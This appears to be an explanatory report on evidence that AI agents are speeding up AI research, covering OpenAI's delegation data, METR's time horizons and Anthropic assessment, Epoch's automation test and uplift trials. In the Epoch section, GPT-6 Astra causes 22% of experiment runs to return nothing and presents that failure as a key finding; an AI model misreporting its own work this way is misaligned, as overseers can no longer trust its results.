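OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise from 23% to 46%. There is some evidence that the assignments did change. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, researchers were using them more for every kind of task, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, the work at which agents succeed most often.

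As a rough calculation, suppose agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 20% on everything else. Monitoring would then have to grow from 5% to 44% of the two-to-four-hour tasks to raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%. A shift that big seems unlikely, so the models probably did improve. But researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over within each kind of work, which this calculation doesn't account for.

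Researchers' accounts fit the weak results on METR's judgment tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

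Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, quotes OpenAI's own view that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, thinks these figures undermine the best-known charts of AI progress. He published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) on 21 November, the day after METR's post. In September, he had already argued against the belief that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

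He argues that METR's time horizons, and forecasts that extrapolate them, badly overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He thinks this is partly because benchmarks need tasks that can be mechanically marked as pass or fail, which favors well-defined tasks over the messier work of a real job. He credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it, and cites the November post as an example.

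Naam measures the gap by comparing models' horizons, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, on benchmarks and inside companies. He uses models' ECI scores to estimate the benchmark horizons METR would find. When he matches the models on both sides, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the one he derives from OpenAI's data and 41 times the one from Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, the ratios are 111 and 114.

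His largest ratios concern the best models available on 1 September. Naam estimates their 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. Dividing shows what he thinks agents can do inside the companies:

- OpenAI: 26.7 hours ÷ 133 ≈ 12 minutes
- Google: 26.7 hours ÷ 177 ≈ 9 minutes

So the benchmarks suggest that the best agents can reliably do more than half a week's work, while the companies' data suggest about ten minutes' worth.

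Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's leading model. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fits his conclusion. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with humans still involved.

### Checking the 12 minutes

OpenAI's published success rates make a rough check possible. Suppose success on delegated tasks follows METR's S-shaped curve, and take the middle of each range on a doubling scale, about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. In October, success fell from 46% to 35% over that one doubling, which gives a slope of about 0.46. Extending the curve in the other direction gives these horizons:

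| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his estimate for OpenAI looks about right. But the 80% horizon is far below the range of the data, which starts at two hours. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have moved only from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2 hours 19 minutes.

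This is relevant to Naam's claim that the gap is widening. He points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The same pattern appears in the table from March to October because success on the longer tasks rose so much that the curve flattened.

At a 50% success rate, where the data are more informative, the time horizon doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's central estimate of 3.6 months and just beyond the 4.9-month upper end of its interval, but it is still exponential growth. The change in what researchers delegate could have pushed this rate up or down.

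The ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. If the ratio stayed constant, agents could do on real work in 18 months what they can do on benchmarks now. If the horizon on real work doubles more slowly, every five months, the ratio would nearly double each year and the delay would keep growing.

### What could explain the gap?

In an addendum, Naam discusses three criticisms: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

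The first criticism weakens his largest ratios. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, or more than three work weeks. But Faisal reports that the best models of late 2026 can complete tasks of about one work week, or 40 hours. With the typical slope, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times Naam's 12 minutes. The conversion from ECI therefore probably inflates the ratio of 133 by a factor of three or more. The ratios of 33 and 41 are consistent with this estimate.

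It is harder to tell whether Anthropic is far ahead. Its internal models might be, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that its public model Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top ECI score with GPT-6 Astra. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The measure can't be converted into a horizon because it isn't a success rate for tasks of a given length. Given the lack of data, Naam calls on Anthropic to publish as much detail as OpenAI has.

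Impossible tasks could make the 80% horizon much shorter. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, but nobody does this for the requests researchers type while working. Researchers sometimes ask for a result that doesn't exist, or for work that depends on a file the agent can't open. If one delegated task in five were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of all tasks. Counting only the possible tasks, the agents' October success rates would be 57.5% and about 44%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 44. That increase, a factor of 2.7, would still leave most of the gap.

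Another possible cause is that OpenAI and METR are counting different people's hours. METR's task lengths are for someone new to the project, who may take 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI might list a task at about two to eight hours that METR would list at 40. At 50% success, the gap between 40 hours and 2 hours 13 minutes is 18-fold, so the difference in familiarity might explain much of it, or conceivably all. If OpenAI's estimates are also for a newcomer, familiarity would explain none of the gap.

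Kinniment and colleagues found that models did worse on costlier tasks. Those results are closer to OpenAI's internal figures, but cost can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if models' horizon on costly tasks were half their usual one, Naam's ratio of 33 would fall only to about 16, removing one of five doublings.

Together, these explanations could account for most of the factor of 33. A fivefold difference in familiarity, one impossible task in five and a halving for cost would combine to make a factor of about 27. But each assumption is uncertain, and they may overlap. For example, some costly tasks may also be the ones where familiarity helps most.

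Researchers' choice of tasks may instead inflate the measured success rate. They presumably do some of the work themselves when they don't trust an agent with it, and OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Agents would therefore probably succeed less often across all the work in a research job than on the part that researchers delegate. But trying an agent takes little effort, so researchers may also give it tasks they expect it to fail.

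Naam seems right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can take over a researcher's week of work. Even if one task in five is impossible, OpenAI's agents would reach 80% success only on tasks of under an hour. But his ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and they are weak evidence that progress on real work is slow, because OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks at least doubled in seven months.

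### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's work and judged the results by the standard it applies to people. In the latest round, Hong's November test, none of the six models met that standard.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. Epoch graded each result against a rubric listing the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

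Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on the rubric. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the score doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may be meeting the easier requirements. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

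One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be serious in any research group. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that looked only for a completed report would have missed the error.

On a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 made a graph so crowded with information that it didn't communicate well, even though Epoch had given it many examples of the house style. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart from the same assignment. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

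The test covers few tasks, and Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so the results are better evidence about research work in general than about work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. The standard is also demanding, since a capable freelancer in their first week might fail some of the same tasks.

The results show how a model can lead the benchmarks and still not finish a job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example suggests a model might improve for a long time without finishing a task, and then start finishing it quite suddenly.

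Epoch dropped a basic chart-making exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

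## Does better test performance mean faster AI research?

Models that can't finish a researcher's job alone could still make that researcher much faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the route from better models to faster progress into three steps:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
2. The extra labour adds to a company's total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
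3. More effort produces more capable models, and the cycle starts again.

Any of these steps can fail. Researchers may be unable to use much of what the models produce, they may lack the chips to test all their ideas, or each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### What tests of public models can show

METR's tests are most informative about research labour. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models can complete increasingly long verifiable tasks but are still weak at work that requires judgment.

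An AI model's work can pass a test without being good enough to use. In a March note, METR looked at code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. At that rate, a score of 80% would mean that about 40% of the agent's attempts were usable as written. With feedback from a maintainer, the agent might be able to fix many of the others.

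The tests provide only limited evidence about computing power. When METR ran agents on the full NanoGPT Speedrun, the main cost was experiments, not labour. If experiments made up 80% of a research project's cost and labour 20%, free labour would cut the total by only a fifth, unless it also reduced the number of experiments. A model with good judgment could need fewer experiments by choosing them well, but public models are weakest in judgment.

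The tests show that models are getting better, but they can't show why. A doubling time of 3.6 months would look the same whether it came from AI labour, more chips or a lucky discovery about training.

### Timing people who work with AI

A more direct approach is to measure uplift, the gain in a person's speed or output from working with a given model. METR's first uplift trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025.

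METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but decided the data were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If these developers gained the most from AI, the trial would understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

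METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of a different study design. Everyone worked with AI, so nobody had a reason to decline to take part for fear of losing it. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training on a smaller set of examples.

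Participants with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is a large gain for models released only about four months apart, and it excludes any speed-up Opus 4.6 already gave over working without AI.

However, measuring time saved can make a small difference in results look large. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 100 minutes to 50 in the first 4.4 hours, and to 48 by the end. Someone with Fable 5 who reached 48 minutes after 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, but at that point their script would be only 4% faster than the other group's. Optimization often slows like this once people have found the easy gains.

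The task is also verifiable and covers only part of a researcher's job. If such tasks take up 30% of someone's time and nothing else gets faster, a 1.8-fold speed-up on them makes the whole job only about 15% faster.

An accidental experiment with the same model gave a much less impressive result. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June, and developers who had been using it in Anthropic's coding tool mostly went back to Opus 4.8 for about two and a half weeks. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a paper on the episode by Yining Hua of Harvard. The rate at which developers got code merged into projects barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 had no reliable effect on that rate either, but starting to use a coding agent raised it far more.

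The two results are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the pilot's Opus 4.6, so developers probably lost less by going back to it. Merging code also depends on people having time to review it, which a better model may not change. Unlike the pilot, Hua's study covers real work, but merged code is a poor measure of research, and the developers were not randomly chosen.

### Counting a company's output

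AI companies have records of their own staff doing real research with the companies' newest models. No outside trial can match these records, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

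The argument needs a model of how coding combines with the rest of the job. In a common one, called Cobb-Douglas, research output is

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is coding's share of the job. If the amount of other work stays the same and code increases eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 2.8 if coding is half the job and 2 if it is a third.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. One commenter on Kwa's post describes using code that is easy to produce to test more product ideas, while finding good ones about as often as before. In that case, the amount of code rises much faster than useful research.

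Another commenter considers a strict bottleneck, where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, making it instant would at most double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck, unless researchers now throw much of the code away.

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps, but METR found little value in the survey that Anthropic used for its February risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

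METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. One reason was that METR's own tests had indicated the model was incapable of research in key areas. Capability tests are useful for this kind of negative finding because a model that fails the tasks can't be doing the research, even if its users believe it is.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

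METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt so far to combine these kinds of evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

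METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's, which covers only capabilities on well-specified tasks.

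The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2× (roughly 1.3–3×) |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| AECI with other developers' models included | 1.4× |

The lowest figure, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

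Much of the acceleration doesn't show up in public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models don't fit that account. This is partly why METR's results for public models can be consistent with a recent acceleration at Anthropic without showing it clearly.

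#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI's share of the increase would be 0.8 times the old pace. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

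METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models, the most obvious rival explanation, didn't cause the acceleration. But it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and it calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain.

Readers can't check that percentage because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it and most of METR's strongest evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said these confidential details could help competitors move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down.

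Publishing all the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

The process also had some problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

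Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, it is less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. He also writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

#### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic had studied the same question for its August risk report. In the public version, it said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

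METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. This is just below the figure of 2 in Anthropic's safety policy, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

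This shows the main weakness of company records as evidence. Anthropic had the best information available, but it also decided how to summarize it for the public, on a question whose answer could trigger its own safety rules.

#### Acceleration without full automation

A company's research can speed up a great deal before AI can do all of it. In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking this possibility.

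For example, METR thought in its September observations that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain. It had tested the model only through Anthropic's API, with some additional information from the company, and it refers readers to the later assessment for a fuller picture.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found in that assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR thought that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably but that people were still essential to it.

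### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times as fast.

In her calculation, models improve through more computing power for training and through better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. AI has sped up only the work on algorithms, so this work has to become more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double.

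Suppose growth in computing power provides a share s of normal progress, and algorithms the remaining 1 − s. To double the total while computing power grows as before, algorithms must provide 2 − s. Their progress must therefore speed up by a factor of

(2 − s) / (1 − s)

This is 2.5 if computing power normally provides a third of progress, and 3 if it provides half. Cotra also gives about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

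Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model in which the two matter about equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after several months researchers need even more help to maintain the new pace. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes. Ten times as many staff would achieve less, because large teams have to coordinate.

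The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Speeding up algorithms two to three times would take only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour if labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but about 10 to 39 times the labour if the exponent were 0.3. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. METR's criticism of the February survey is a reason to give these reports little weight, even though the two numbers are close.

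METR's pilot neither confirms nor rules out a tenfold uplift. It compared two AI models with each other, and Anthropic's staff have stronger models than Fable 5. Four successive 1.8-fold gains would multiply to about 10.5, but nobody has shown that gains on a script-optimizing task apply to research as a whole.

### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

By default, Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers more and more. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

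After the Anthropic assessment, Davidson thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is already much better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. He thinks it only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without faster growth in computing power. His reasons for the smaller change follow the three steps of the cycle.

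He thinks the evidence is strongest on the first step, since a moderate rise in models' capability brought a large rise in research labour.

On the second step, he considers the view that computing power strictly limits research, so that extra labour hardly helps. He thinks the strong form of this view is ruled out, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its computing power grew no faster than before. But he always thought a shortage of computing power was more likely to start to matter later, and a doubling can't rule that out. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, in which case researchers couldn't find them until their company had more chips.

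His view on the third step has changed only a little. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not from extra effort. The acceleration must have a cause, so someone who doubts that AI caused it should conclude that research effort now produces more progress than it used to.

Cotra's own arithmetic shows why compounding is uncertain. If computing power provides between a third and a half of normal progress, doubling the old pace takes about 6 to 9 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and quadrupling it takes about 30 to 49 times. The second doubling therefore needs a further increase of about fivefold, and progress will compound only if better models supply that labour quickly enough.

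If uplift rose 1.8-fold every four months, as in METR's pilot, it would increase fivefold in about eleven months, which is fast enough for the loop to matter a great deal. But the pilot measured one verifiable task, and uplift could grow much more slowly for choosing research directions or interpreting ambiguous results.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about bottlenecks that haven't appeared yet. According to Lorica, METR found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Davidson takes this as evidence for a stronger loop. But as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR was able to search for them.

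Davidson still thinks the loop may or may not strengthen. Even if it never does, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which he believes is already more than people can handle.
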